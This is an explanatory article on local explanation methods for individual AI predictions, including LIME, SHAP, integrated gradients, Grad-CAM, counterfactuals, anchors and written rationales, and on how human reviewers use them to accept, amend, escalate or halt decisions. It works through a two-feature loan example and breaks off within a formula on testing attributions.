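# Explanations of single AI predictions and how human reviewers use them to judge a decision

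## What is being explained and what the reviewer decides

A local explanation is an account of why an AI system gave one particular output, such as declining a loan application or flagging a scan. The system takes in facts about a case and returns a score, such as a 0.60 risk of default, or a recommendation, such as "decline". In lending, medicine and public administration, a person often reviews the output before anyone acts on it, sometimes because the law requires it. The explanation is meant to help this reviewer decide what to do with that output.

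In a simplified example, a loan system recommends declining anyone whose estimated risk of default is 0.40 or more. It uses two features, or pieces of input: whether the applicant's debt is high and whether the file shows a missed payment. An applicant with neither scores 0.20 and serves as the reference applicant, the baseline for comparison. High debt or a missed payment alone raises the score to 0.30, but both together raise it to 0.60. The two separate increases of 0.10 add up to only half of the combined increase of 0.40, so the features have more effect together than separately. The applicant under review has both on file, so the system recommends a decline. But the reviewer knows that the missed payment is a bank's recording error. Without it, the system would have returned 0.30 and recommended approval.

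### One output, or the model as a whole

Researchers divide explanations by scope. Local explanations concern a single prediction, and global explanations concern the model's behaviour over all its possible inputs. *Regional Explanations* (2026) still uses this distinction. A global explanation of the loan system would be that debt and missed payments each raise the risk, and raise it more together. This is useful to whoever approves the system for use, but it doesn't explain why this applicant got 0.60 when another with the same debt got 0.30.

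A global account can be right about the model and still leave out the reason for every individual decision. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) trained a classifier to separate one species of iris, versicolor, from two others using four measurements of each flower. Petal length and width together mattered most, but the classifier classed setosa flowers as "not versicolor" because their petals were smaller, and virginica flowers as "not versicolor" because their petals were larger. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) gives a lending example in which income may be enough to settle the decision for one applicant, whatever that applicant's age, yet settle little across the model as a whole if outcomes depend on how features combine.

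Local explanations take several forms. A feature attribution assigns each feature a number for how much it contributed to the output. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output, such as removing the missed payment in the loan example. A written rationale is an account that a language model writes in ordinary language, including its step-by-step reasoning.

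Any of these can be more or less faithful, depending on how well it reflects what determined the output. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, which introduced the widely used method LIME, concede that an explanation often can't be completely faithful unless it is the complete description of the model. They ask only that it match the model's behaviour on inputs close to the case. An explanation may look absurd and still be perfectly faithful, in which case the problem lies with the system.

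### The reviewer's options

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes interventions available to overseers of an AI system, including correcting an output, escalating a decision and halting a process. Reviewers can also let the output stand, which is the ordinary case, so they have four options: accept, amend, escalate and halt.

One of their worked examples is a hospital that uses software to mark suspected bleeding on head CT scans. The radiologist accepts the output if they also see a bleed where the software marked one, and amends it by changing the report if the mark is a false alarm. If the image is ambiguous, the radiologist can escalate it to a senior colleague. If false alarms keep turning up for one group of patients, the clinical lead can halt use of the software for that group until someone has checked it, and tell the vendor.

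A reviewer can amend a decision in two ways. The loan reviewer could delete the false entry and run the system again, or leave the file alone and approve the loan despite the 0.60. The applicant gets the money either way, but in the second case the false entry stays on file and will count against them next time. Both are overrides, because an override is any final decision that differs from the one the system recommended. A count of overrides therefore does not distinguish reviewers who rejected the system's assessment from those who fixed a clerical mistake.

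Not every reviewer has all four options. Gaube and colleagues list authority, skill and willingness among the things an overseer needs in order to act, and in their hospital the clinical lead has the power to suspend, while the radiologist sees the errors. Halting also needs more evidence than a single case usually provides. One false payment entry is a reason to amend, but fifty from the same bank in a month would be a reason to halt.

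### What the reviewer has to go on

A reviewer choosing among these options can use the explanation, their knowledge of the domain and the case, and what they know about how often, and on which cases, the system has been right. Each can reveal a fault that the others don't.

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism in a collection of old newsgroup posts. It classified 94% of the held-out test messages correctly. But the explanation of a single prediction showed that the classifier relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The test score could not reveal this problem because the test messages came from the same collection and shared its quirks. A theologian would not have spotted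 it from the predicted labels either, since most of them were correct. Even with the explanation, it took a person who knew what the words meant to recognize that they were bad reasons for the prediction.

Knowledge of the case lets a reviewer catch errors in the data that the system cannot detect. The loan system calculated its score from the bank's false entry, so a perfectly faithful explanation would correctly list the missed payment as a reason for the decline. The explanation does help the reviewer see that the error matters, since a wrong entry in a field with no effect on the score would be worth fixing but would not change the decision. Having different information from the system is one way a person can contribute to the decision. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (2022) simulated this situation by giving a machine and a stand-in for the human different sets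 of features and letting each learn its own prediction rule. The amount and kind of benefit from combining the two changed with how many features they shared.

The system's past record shows how often it is wrong. An explanation can list sensible-looking features even when the system is wrong one time in three, and knowing an applicant well doesn't show how accurate the system was on the last thousand applicants. But the record has gaps too. For example, a lender never learns whether the people it declined would have repaid.

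How far a system's track record can guide single decisions depends on the kind of errors it makes. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, separate systematic errors, which a person can learn to recognise, from random ones, which have no identifiable pattern. If all the errors are random and undetectable, reviewing cases individually does not help. The reviewer should always follow the system if it is more accurate on average than the reviewer, and never if it is less accurate. Case-by-case review helps when the errors have a pattern, such as errors on files from a bank with careless records. This reasoning assumes the reviewer has no outside information. A loan reviewer who has such information can catch a one-off recording error even though it has no pattern.

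### Following, overriding and agreeing

Once the truth about a case is known, the reviewer's choice to follow or override falls into one of four cells.

| | Reviewer follows | Reviewer overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **System right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **System wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate override |

Reviewers over-rely on a system when they follow it though it is wrong, and under-rely on it when they reject it though it is right. According to *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), appropriate reliance is commonly defined as agreeing with correct recommendations and disagreeing with incorrect ones. In a yes-or-no decision, overriding a wrong recommendation always produces the right answer. It may not when there are more possible answers, since a doctor can reject one wrong diagnosis and write down another.

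The rate at which reviewers agree with the system is easy to count but nearly useless as a measure of how well they review. Suppose the system is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases. A reviewer who overrides only the ten wrong outputs agrees with it 90% of the time and gets all 100 cases right. A second reviewer, who overrides ten correct outputs instead, also agrees 90% of the time but gets only 80 cases right. A third approves every output without reading it, agrees 100% of the time and gets 90 cases right. The agreement rate is the same for the best and worst of these reviewers, and highest for the one who read nothing. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes the same distinction, defining the probability that a person follows the system separately from the person's ability to tell one situation from another.

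Even agreement with correct outputs is ambiguous. The reviewer may have weighed the recommendation and found it sound, or may simply have held the same view already. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) states the consequence: when a person's first decision and the system's advice coincide, nobody can infer reliance from the result. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask people to decide once before they see the advice and again afterwards, and count only the cases where the first decision and the advice differ. This yields two rates:

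- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the system was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was right at first and the system was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Studies differ over which cases to count, which makes their results harder to compare. When the person and the system both start out wrong and the person keeps their answer, the table above counts this as over-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues exclude the case because it is impossible to tell objectively whether the person relied on the system or on their own judgement. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used the broader approach, ten used the narrower one and two used a third, based on whether the system's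 influence helped or harmed. Eight of the 22 reported agreement rates. Twenty collected a first decision before showing the advice, but outside the laboratory there is no such record if the reviewer sees the recommendation on opening the file.

Complementarity is a more demanding goal: reviewer and system together being more accurate than either alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write it as a condition on the errors made over a set of cases:

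error(together) < min(error(reviewer), error(system))

If the system gets 90 cases in 100 right and the reviewer alone gets 80, complementarity requires the pair to get at least 91 right. A reviewer who accepts every prediction gets only 90, so the reviewer has to override some predictions, and those overrides have to be right more often than wrong.

This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. A reviewer who is right 55% of the time and a system that is right 60% of the time meet it if together they are right 62% of the time, which is too low for a hospital. Ferrario and colleagues also point out that a gain over the whole set can hide losses for a subgroup, and that the calculation needs the true answers, which are missing when the decision is made. The loan reviewer can't use it to decide whether to override the system on this file. Ferrario and colleagues would treat it as one piece of evidence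 that a particular way of working with a particular system has been reliable so far.

### From rules to opaque models

The idea of asking a program for its reasons goes back to MYCIN, a 1970s research program that used hand-written if-then rules to advise physicians on infections. Its explanations began as a debugging aid, according to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter by members of the project. Edward Shortliffe had added a command, RULE, that displayed the current rule as programming code, and the team realised that an English version would partly justify the program's questions to a doctor. Randall Davis later renamed the command WHY and added another, HOW. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session in which MYCIN asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. The user types WHY and gets the rule that needs the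 answer. Asked how it had established that the organism was gram-negative, the program replies "You said so" and cites the question where the user had entered it, so a physician who had typed the wrong answer would know where to look. Gorry, whose group at M.I.T. worked on kidney disease, had argued in 1973 that a program should identify its steps and facts so that an expert could correct them. MYCIN's developers also listed persuasion among their reasons for building explanations, and *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) recounts that physicians ignored advice that came without a rationale. When the program is wrong, persuading doctors conflicts with helping them find its mistakes.

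MYCIN's explanations were translations of its own rules, but a model that has learned from data usually has no such rules. In 2009, Baehrens and colleagues observed that the classifiers of the time, except decision trees, gave no reasons for individual cases, and proposed a procedure for explaining any classifier's decisions. The abbreviation XAI, for explainable AI, dates from 2004, but *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) credits its popularity to a later programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. The paper counts among the prominent methods LIME, from 2016, and Grad-CAM, from 2017, which highlights regions of an image. LIME varies a model's input, records the outputs and fits a simpler model to them, without using the original model's internal workings. Its explanations are therefore reconstructions, and can misrepresent the system in a way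 that MYCIN's translated rules could not.

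## How the main explanation methods work

Many explanation methods run the system again on altered versions of the case. They differ in which alterations they try and in what they show the reviewer. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) lists three types as the most prevalent in decision support: feature attributions, counterfactual explanations and examples of similar cases. The standard techniques for the first two mostly appeared between 2016 and 2018 and are still in use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, covers LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM.

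The loan system is small enough to work several of these by hand. Let D be 1 if the applicant's debt is high and 0 if not, and let M be 1 if the file shows a missed payment and 0 if not. Then:

score = 0.20 + 0.10D + 0.10M + 0.20DM

The last term is the interaction, which adds 0.20 only when both problems are on file, as they are for the applicant under review.

### LIME

The simple model that LIME fits only has to match the system near the case. Building it takes four steps:

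1. Divide the case into parts that a person can understand, such as the words of a message or patches of an image.
2. Make many altered copies with some of the parts removed, and run the system on each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
4. Fit a simple model to the system's outputs, usually a weighted sum of a few parts, so that it matches the close copies best.

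Ribeiro and colleagues write this as a search for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

f is the system, and L adds up the squared differences between f and g over all the copies, each multiplied by the copy's closeness weight π. This weight falls with distance as exp(−distance²/σ²), and the person running LIME chooses the width σ. The term Ω penalises complexity, in practice by capping the number of parts g may use.

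The reviewer sees a short list of parts of the input, each with a positive or negative weight. In one example from the paper, a model predicts that a patient has flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

The loan applicant's file has only four possible versions: both problems (score 0.60), high debt only (0.30), a missed payment only (0.30) and neither (0.20). Because the two features interact, no weighted sum of them fits all four scores exactly, so the best fit depends on how much each version counts. If all four count equally, each feature gets a weight of 0.20. If a file with one change counts a third as much as the original, and the file with two changes a ninth as much, each weight rises to 0.25. As the more distant files count for less and less, the weights approach 0.30, which is how far the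 score falls when either problem alone is removed from the original file. Two reviewers could therefore see weights of 0.20 and 0.30 for the same decision, both from correctly computed LIME explanations.

The choice of parts also limits what an explanation can express. For images, LIME usually greys out patches of similar pixels, and Ribeiro and colleagues concede that this can't explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", since the tone isn't in any one patch. The scale of the output changes what the weights mean. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes fitting the simple model to log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), instead of to probabilities. With all four loan files counted equally, the weights on that scale are about 0.90 each, and a reviewer who read them as changes in the probability of default would be badly wrong. When there are more than a few parts, LIME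 tries only a random sample of copies, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as a source of uncertainty in the explanation.

### Shapley values and SHAP

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. Each member's share is the average amount they add when they join, across every order in which the members could join. To explain a prediction, the same method divides the score among the features.

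The two loan features can be added in either order. If high debt is added first, it raises the score from 0.20 to 0.30, and the missed payment then raises it to 0.60. If the missed payment is added first, it raises the score by 0.10, and high debt then raises it by 0.30. Each feature adds 0.10 in one order and 0.30 in the other, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.20. The two values sum to 0.40, the full rise above the reference applicant's score.

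With n features, the value for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features. The first bracket is the share of all feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature i, and the second is what feature i adds when the features in S are already present. With two features, S is either empty or holds the other feature, and the first bracket is 1/2 in both cases.

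SHAP, introduced by Lundberg and Lee (2017) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applies this formula to machine-learning models. They proved that, among methods that give each feature a number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values have all three of the following properties. The numbers plus a base value equal the system's actual score. A feature absent from the case gets zero. If the system changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its number does not fall.

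LIME with its usual settings can fail the first of these. When all four loan files count equally, its simple model gives the applicant 0.55 instead of 0.60. Lundberg and Lee also found closeness weights that make LIME's fitting step return Shapley values, and used them to build Kernel SHAP. These weights make the simple model match the system exactly at the reference case and the case under review. In the loan example, the simple model's score has to rise from 0.20 to 0.60 in two equal steps, so each feature gets 0.20.

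A SHAP display is typically a bar chart. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) shows one for a borrower with an above-average risk of default, in which the loan amount accounts for about 2.5 percentage points of the estimated risk.

The proof determines how to divide the score once v(S), the score with only some features present, is defined, but v(S) can be defined in different ways. A model normally needs a value for every feature, so someone has to choose what replaces the absent ones. The simplest choice is a single reference case. Suppose the lender compares the applicant with someone who has high debt and no missed payment. The reference score is now 0.30, the missed payment is assigned 0.30, and high debt is assigned 0 because both people have it. SHAP software often averages over many reference cases. Averaging over just this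 person and the original reference applicant gives 0.10 for debt and 0.25 for the missed payment, above a base value of 0.25.

When features are correlated, there are two further ways to handle absent features. The first fills them in with values from other people, even if the resulting combination makes no sense. The second averages only over people who share the features that are present. Suppose that the system ignores addresses, and that the applicants living in one district are exactly those with a missed payment. The first option gives the district no credit, but its calculation includes impossible people, such as a resident of that district with no missed payment. The second gives the district part of the credit, because knowing the district reveals the missed payment.

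Specialists disagree about which approach is better. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing and colleagues recommend the first for almost all uses, while Aas and colleagues prefer the second for risk management because the first tests models on unrealistic inputs. The first seems better for a reviewer who wants to know what moved this applicant's score, because it never credits a feature the system did not use.

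Exact SHAP values also take a long time to compute, because the calculation requires the model's score for every combination of present and absent features. With 20 features, there are over a million combinations. Kernel SHAP uses only a sample of them. TreeSHAP, a variant for models made of decision trees, uses the trees' structure to compute exact values quickly.

### Integrated gradients

For neural networks, explanations based on gradients take less computation. A gradient measures how fast the output changes with a tiny change in each input, and standard software computes it for all inputs in one pass. But the gradient at the case being explained can be misleading. For example, a score might rise from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 1 and then stay flat. If the input is 2, the gradient is zero, even though this input caused the whole rise.

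Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solve this by collecting gradients along the straight line from a reference case x′ to the case x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The integral is the average gradient for input i along the line, and the factor in front is how far that input moved. On the line from the reference applicant to the loan applicant, D and M rise together from 0 to 1. The gradient for the missed payment is 0.10 + 0.20D, which rises from 0.10 to 0.30 and averages 0.20. High debt gets 0.20 in the same way, so the result agrees with the Shapley values. The attributions always add up to the difference between the two scores, so developers can use this to check the computation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points along the line are usually enough to approximate the integral within 5%.

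Integrated gradients agrees with Shapley here partly by luck. Its calculation uses the system's behaviour at in-between values that no applicant has, such as half a missed payment. If the last term of the loan formula were 0.20D²M, every real applicant would get the same score as before, but integrated gradients would assign about 0.23 to debt and 0.17 to the missed payment. The Shapley values would stay at 0.20 each because they use only the four real scores. Sundararajan and colleagues show that the methods also differ when the output is the smaller of two inputs. If the reference is zero for both and the inputs are 1 and 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while Shapley splits it equally. They call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

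They also proved that the straight line is the only path that always treats two inputs with identical roles alike. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that later papers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and offer four sets of conditions under which the method is unique within a defined class. The method still requires a reference case. For images this is usually a black picture, so the formula gives every black pixel a value of zero, even if its darkness mattered to the network's prediction.

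The reviewer usually sees the values as colours on the input. Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The highlighted pixels clustered on what appeared to be lesions, with positive values around the edges and negative ones inside. This pattern suggests that the network was responding to the lesions' boundaries.

### Grad-CAM heat maps

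Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) is a method for convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through successive layers of filters. Each filter produces a feature map, a small grid of numbers that records where in the image the filter responded. Grad-CAM combines the maps from the last of these layers, where the filters respond to large structures such as parts of objects and the maps still show where those structures are.

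The user first picks a class, such as "bleed". For each feature map Aᵏ, the method computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell and averages these gradients into one weight, αₖ. A filter whose activity raises the score for "bleed" gets a positive weight. The heat map is then

ReLU( Σₖ αₖAᵏ )

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Software enlarges the result to the size of the image and lays it on top in colour. This takes one run of the network and a partial pass backwards, which makes it much faster than covering up parts of the image one at a time.

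The same image has a different map for each class. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" covers the cat and the map for "dog" covers the dog. Selvaraju and colleagues also found that maps from earlier layers separate the classes less well.

A Grad-CAM map is coarse. In the networks Selvaraju and colleagues tested, it had 14 by 14 cells, so each cell would be about 37 pixels wide on a CT slice of 512 by 512 pixels. The map also leaves out evidence against the class, because ReLU removes it, and its values do not add up to the score as SHAP values do. A radiologist can use the map to see whether the software responded to the suspicious spot or to something at the edge of the scan, but not whether it treated the spot as blood because of its brightness, its shape or something else. Selvaraju and colleagues address part of this problem by multiplying the Grad-CAM map by a finer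 pixel-level map, which in their example brings out the stripes that distinguish a tiger cat.

### Correcting a wrong input

Rerunning the system without the falsely recorded missed payment lowers its output from 0.60, a decline, to 0.30, an approval. The attribution gives the missed payment 0.20, so the loan reviewer would naturally subtract that from 0.60 and get 0.40. Because 0.40 is still a decline, the reviewer would wrongly conclude that the applicant fails even with a clean payment record.

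The missed payment adds 0.10 to the score by itself and another 0.20 in combination with high debt. Shapley values and integrated gradients both split that 0.20 equally between the two features, so they attribute a total of 0.20 to the missed payment. This attribution is correct, but it does not measure the effect of removing the missed payment, which would eliminate the whole interaction and lower the score by 0.30.

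Some methods report interactions separately. Sarpong and Commey describe one, the Shapley-Taylor index, which for this applicant would give 0.10 to debt, 0.10 to the missed payment and 0.20 to the pair. A reviewer could then subtract the last two numbers and arrive at 0.30. With an ordinary bar chart, subtracting the bar for an incorrect feature is only safe if that feature doesn't interact with the others and the reference case has the correct value. If a file gives an applicant's income as £20,000, the true figure is £40,000 and the reference income is £30,000, the income bar reflects the difference between £20,000 and £30,000, but the reviewer needs to correct for the difference between £20,000 and £40,000.

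A reviewer who finds a wrong input should rerun the case. It's best to correct the underlying record, since a system may calculate several features from it, such as the number of missed payments and the months since the last one. If the reviewer can't rerun the system, that is a reason to escalate the case to someone who can.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation reports the result of such a rerun. In the loan case, it would read: "The system recommended a decline because the file shows a missed payment. Without it, and with everything else the same, the score would have been 0.30 and the system would have recommended approval." The system computes the 0.30, so the reviewer doesn't have to calculate anything.

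Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed the method mainly for people affected by automated decisions. Their standard example is an applicant who learns that an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 would have secured the loan. The method searches for an altered case x′ that gets a desired output y′ while staying as close as possible to the real case x. It does so by minimising

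λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the desired output and the second penalises distance. The program raises λ until the output is close enough to the target.

Different definitions of distance can produce very different explanations. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race, then looked for changes that would give each student an average prediction. For a student with a grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39, the counterfactual based on plain squared distance lowered the grade average to 1.5 and the exam score only to 38.4. For two other students, this distance produced impossible grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. This happened because grades vary over a much smaller range than exam scores, so even a large change in grades added little to the distance.

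Wachter and colleagues then measured each change relative to how much that feature typically varies among students, and added up the absolute changes. With this distance, the first student's grade average stayed at 3.1 and the exam score fell to 34. Counterfactuals found this way also tend to change few features, which makes them easier to read. For Black students, the counterfactuals included a change of race, which showed that the network's predictions depended on it.

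There is often more than one counterfactual. For the loan applicant, removing the high debt would also bring the score to 0.30, so the two changes are equally small. A reviewer who sees only the counterfactual about debt has no reason to look at the payment record. Wachter and colleagues recommend showing several, and propose using them, among other things, to guide a check for data errors. They vary each input independently, which they defend as sensible for this purpose. A clerk's mistake in one field doesn't change the others. Varying inputs independently is less suitable for advising an applicant, whose income might rise only with a change of job.

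Counterfactuals also depend on the threshold between approval and decline, while attributions of the score don't. Suppose the loan system declined at 0.25 instead of 0.40. The Shapley values would still be 0.20 and 0.20, but removing the missed payment would no longer be enough, because a score of 0.30 would also be a decline. Only removing both problems would lead to approval. Fernández-Loría and colleagues object generally to using importance weights to explain decisions, because the weights don't show whether changing one feature is enough, whether both must change, or whether even that would fail. They define a counterfactual explanation as a set of inputs that changes the decision when all of them change, but not when only some of them do. The loan case has two such sets of one feature each at a threshold of 0.40, and a single set containing both features at 0.25.

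### Anchors

An anchor is an if-then rule that gives conditions sufficient to keep a model's output the same, whereas a counterfactual identifies a change that would alter it. For example, an anchor might state that if the words "not" and "bad" both appear, the model predicts a positive review. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) introduced the method in *Anchors*, partly because users of LIME could not tell how far an explanation applied to other cases. The word "not" might count towards a positive review in "not bad", and a user might wrongly expect the same in "not good".

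A rule's precision is the share of altered cases satisfying the rule that get the same output as the original. Its coverage is the share of all altered cases to which it applies. The method searches for a rule with high coverage whose precision is very likely to reach a set level, 95% in the paper. It starts from an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, running the system on sampled cases until the results show which candidate is the most precise. The sampling is slow, and *MAnchors* (2025) speeds it up by reusing and adapting rules from earlier explanations.

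Ribeiro and colleagues applied the method to data from the Lending Club website. One rule predicts a bad loan if the credit score is 649 or less. Another predicts a good loan if the score is between 649 and 699 and the loan amount is between $5,400 and $10,000. In the simpler loan system, if half the sampled applicants with a missed payment have low debt, "missed payment" alone has a precision of only 50%, so it is not an anchor for a decline. "High debt and a missed payment" has a precision of 100%.

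This rule shows the reviewer that the disputed entry is one of the conditions that keep the decision a decline. It does not show what would happen without the entry, because an anchor gives no information about cases that fall outside its conditions. The rule also depends on the precision level, how the program generates altered cases and how it divides continuous features into ranges. The Alan Turing Institute warns that dividing features this way can create arbitrary thresholds, so the system itself may not use a cut-off such as 649. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that for decision trees of unlimited depth, only anchors with perfect precision are informative.

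### Similar past cases

Haag describes example-based explanations as showing comparable cases from the data with outcomes similar to the system's prediction. A basic version represents each past case as a list of numbers, measures its distance from the case under review and shows the nearest few. For the loan applicant, these would be earlier borrowers with high debt and a missed payment. If the system's scores are accurate, about 60 in 100 of them defaulted.

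The false entry affects this method too, because it causes the method to retrieve the wrong borrowers. If the file were corrected, the nearest cases would be borrowers with high debt and a clean record, of whom about 30 in 100 defaulted.

As with counterfactuals, the choice of examples depends heavily on how the program measures distance. If it compares income in pounds and age in years without rescaling them, a £1,000 difference in income outweighs a 40-year difference in age. For images, developers can compare the numbers that a network computes in one of its later layers rather than the raw pixels, so that two scans count as similar if the network processes them similarly. This ties the examples more closely to the system. Without that tie, the examples may be useful evidence about the applicant or patient but not explain the output, unless the system itself works by comparing cases.

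The result shown beside each example also matters. Past recommendations show only whether the system is consistent, while actual outcomes let the reviewer judge whether the recommendation was good. However, outcomes exist only for applicants who got a loan.

### Written rationales

Language models can now turn any of these explanations into ordinary prose. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, did this for an experiment in which people predicted incomes, reoffending and the results of speed dates. For each prediction made by a decision tree, the researchers used SHAP to find the three features that contributed most, then gave these to GPT-4o with the case and the predicted answer. They instructed it to explain how the features contributed and to add to the SHAP result without replacing it. Participants saw the prediction with a short paragraph of explanation.

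The language model in this arrangement had no part in the prediction, so its text can be no more faithful than the attribution it describes. A rationale for the loan decision might state that high debt and a missed payment each raised the estimated risk by 20 percentage points. This is accurate, but it encourages the same mistaken subtraction as the bar chart, and it sounds more like an explanation of cause and effect. The wording also depends on the prompt. In a second study, Tsuchiya and Baba changed the prompt to give the explanations a different tone, so reviewers can see the same kind of attribution described in quite different words.

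A language model can also make the recommendation itself and write its own rationale. These models generate text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text so far, so step-by-step reasoning written before the answer may influence it. An explanation that the reviewer requests afterwards cannot have influenced the answer. Neither is guaranteed to include the factors that determined the output.

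The reviewer can test such a rationale in the same way as a bar chart, by correcting the disputed fact and running the case again. Many language models give varying answers to the same input, so running both the original and the corrected file several times helps the reviewer distinguish the effect of the correction from ordinary variation.

### Matching the method to the reviewer's question

| Method | Which inputs mattered? | What would change the result? | Which past cases are alike? |
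|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Weights that hold near this case | Rough guide only; rerun to check | No |
| SHAP | Shares of the gap from a reference score | No; rerun the case | No |
| Integrated gradients | Shares of the gap from a reference score | No; rerun the case | No |
| Grad-CAM | Image regions that support one class | No | No |
| Counterfactual | Only the inputs in the change shown | Yes, with the new output | No |
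| Anchor | Conditions that are enough for the output | No; shows what can vary without changing it | Defines a group, but shows no individual cases |
| Similar cases | No | No | Yes, by the chosen measure of distance |
| Written rationale | Those the text names | Only if someone has rerun the case | Only if someone supplies them |

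## Proofs and tests of whether explanations match the system

A correctly computed explanation can still give the reviewer a false belief about the system. In the loan example, the missed payment had a SHAP value of 0.20, but removing it lowered the score by 0.30. Researchers use proofs to show which conclusions a given kind of explanation cannot support. They also run experiments in which they change a model or its input in a known way and check whether the explanation changes to match.

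### What an attribution score does not establish

An input can have a large positive Shapley value even when raising it would lower the score. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with a single input, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. A person with x = 1 scores 2, and the average score is 0, so the Shapley value of x is 2. This person might see the large positive value and try to raise x further, but the score peaks at x = 1, so any change in x would lower the score.

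Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this kind of failure is always possible for a large family of methods. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to the difference between the score for this case and the average score over the reference cases.
- Linearity: if the score is a sum of separate functions of one feature each, every feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

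SHAP and integrated gradients have both. The theorem also assumes that the feature can take a range of values around the case, and that some reference cases lie outside the range the reviewer is asking about. It further assumes that the class of possible models includes ones that behave in any chosen way near the case and follow straight-line segments elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this last condition. The theorem doesn't apply to the loan system, because its two features are yes-or-no, but it would apply if a lender fed exact debt ratios into a neural network.

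To see why the theorem holds, suppose a model uses only the debt ratio, an applicant's ratio is 45%, and the reviewer wants to know whether risk rises or falls with debt at that point. By the two properties, the attribution for debt must equal the applicant's score minus the average reference score. That average depends partly on applicants whose debt ratios are far from 45%, so a model builder can give the attribution any value by changing the model's curve far from 45% and leaving it unchanged nearby. For example, two models might both give the applicant 0.60 and the reference applicants 0.20 on average, so both explanations attribute 0.40 to debt, even though risk is still rising at 45% in one model and has been falling since 40% in the other.

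Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading an attribution as a test between two hypotheses, such as "the risk rises here" and "the risk falls here". Specificity is the probability of recognising a rising model, and sensitivity is the probability of recognising a falling one, each measured on the hardest model of its kind. The theorem is then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A reviewer who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for both, which reaches this limit, so no rule for reading the attribution is guaranteed to do better.

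A reviewer therefore can't infer from a positive SHAP or integrated-gradients score that increasing the feature would increase the output, or from a score of zero that the feature makes no difference. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility rules for clinical trials in which researchers drew the second inference, taking Shapley values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the survival results.

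The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not show that attributions usually mislead. Bilodeau and colleagues also proved that for a simple family of curves, *a*xⁿ − x where *a* is drawn at random, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the slope more than a quarter of the time. Their proof covers one particular case and certain sets of reference cases.

They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 test cases per dataset, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction, recorded how the output changed and compared the change with the attributions. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, sometimes did much better on tables, but every method was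 close to guessing on images. The image result is less relevant to a radiologist, because each feature was a single pixel and a radiologist would ask about a region.

Their alternative is to run the model repeatedly on altered inputs. Suppose the output can change by at most L for each unit of change in a feature, and the reviewer wants to know whether moving the feature by up to δ can change the output by ε. After n random reruns, the probability of detecting a sensitive model is

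1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

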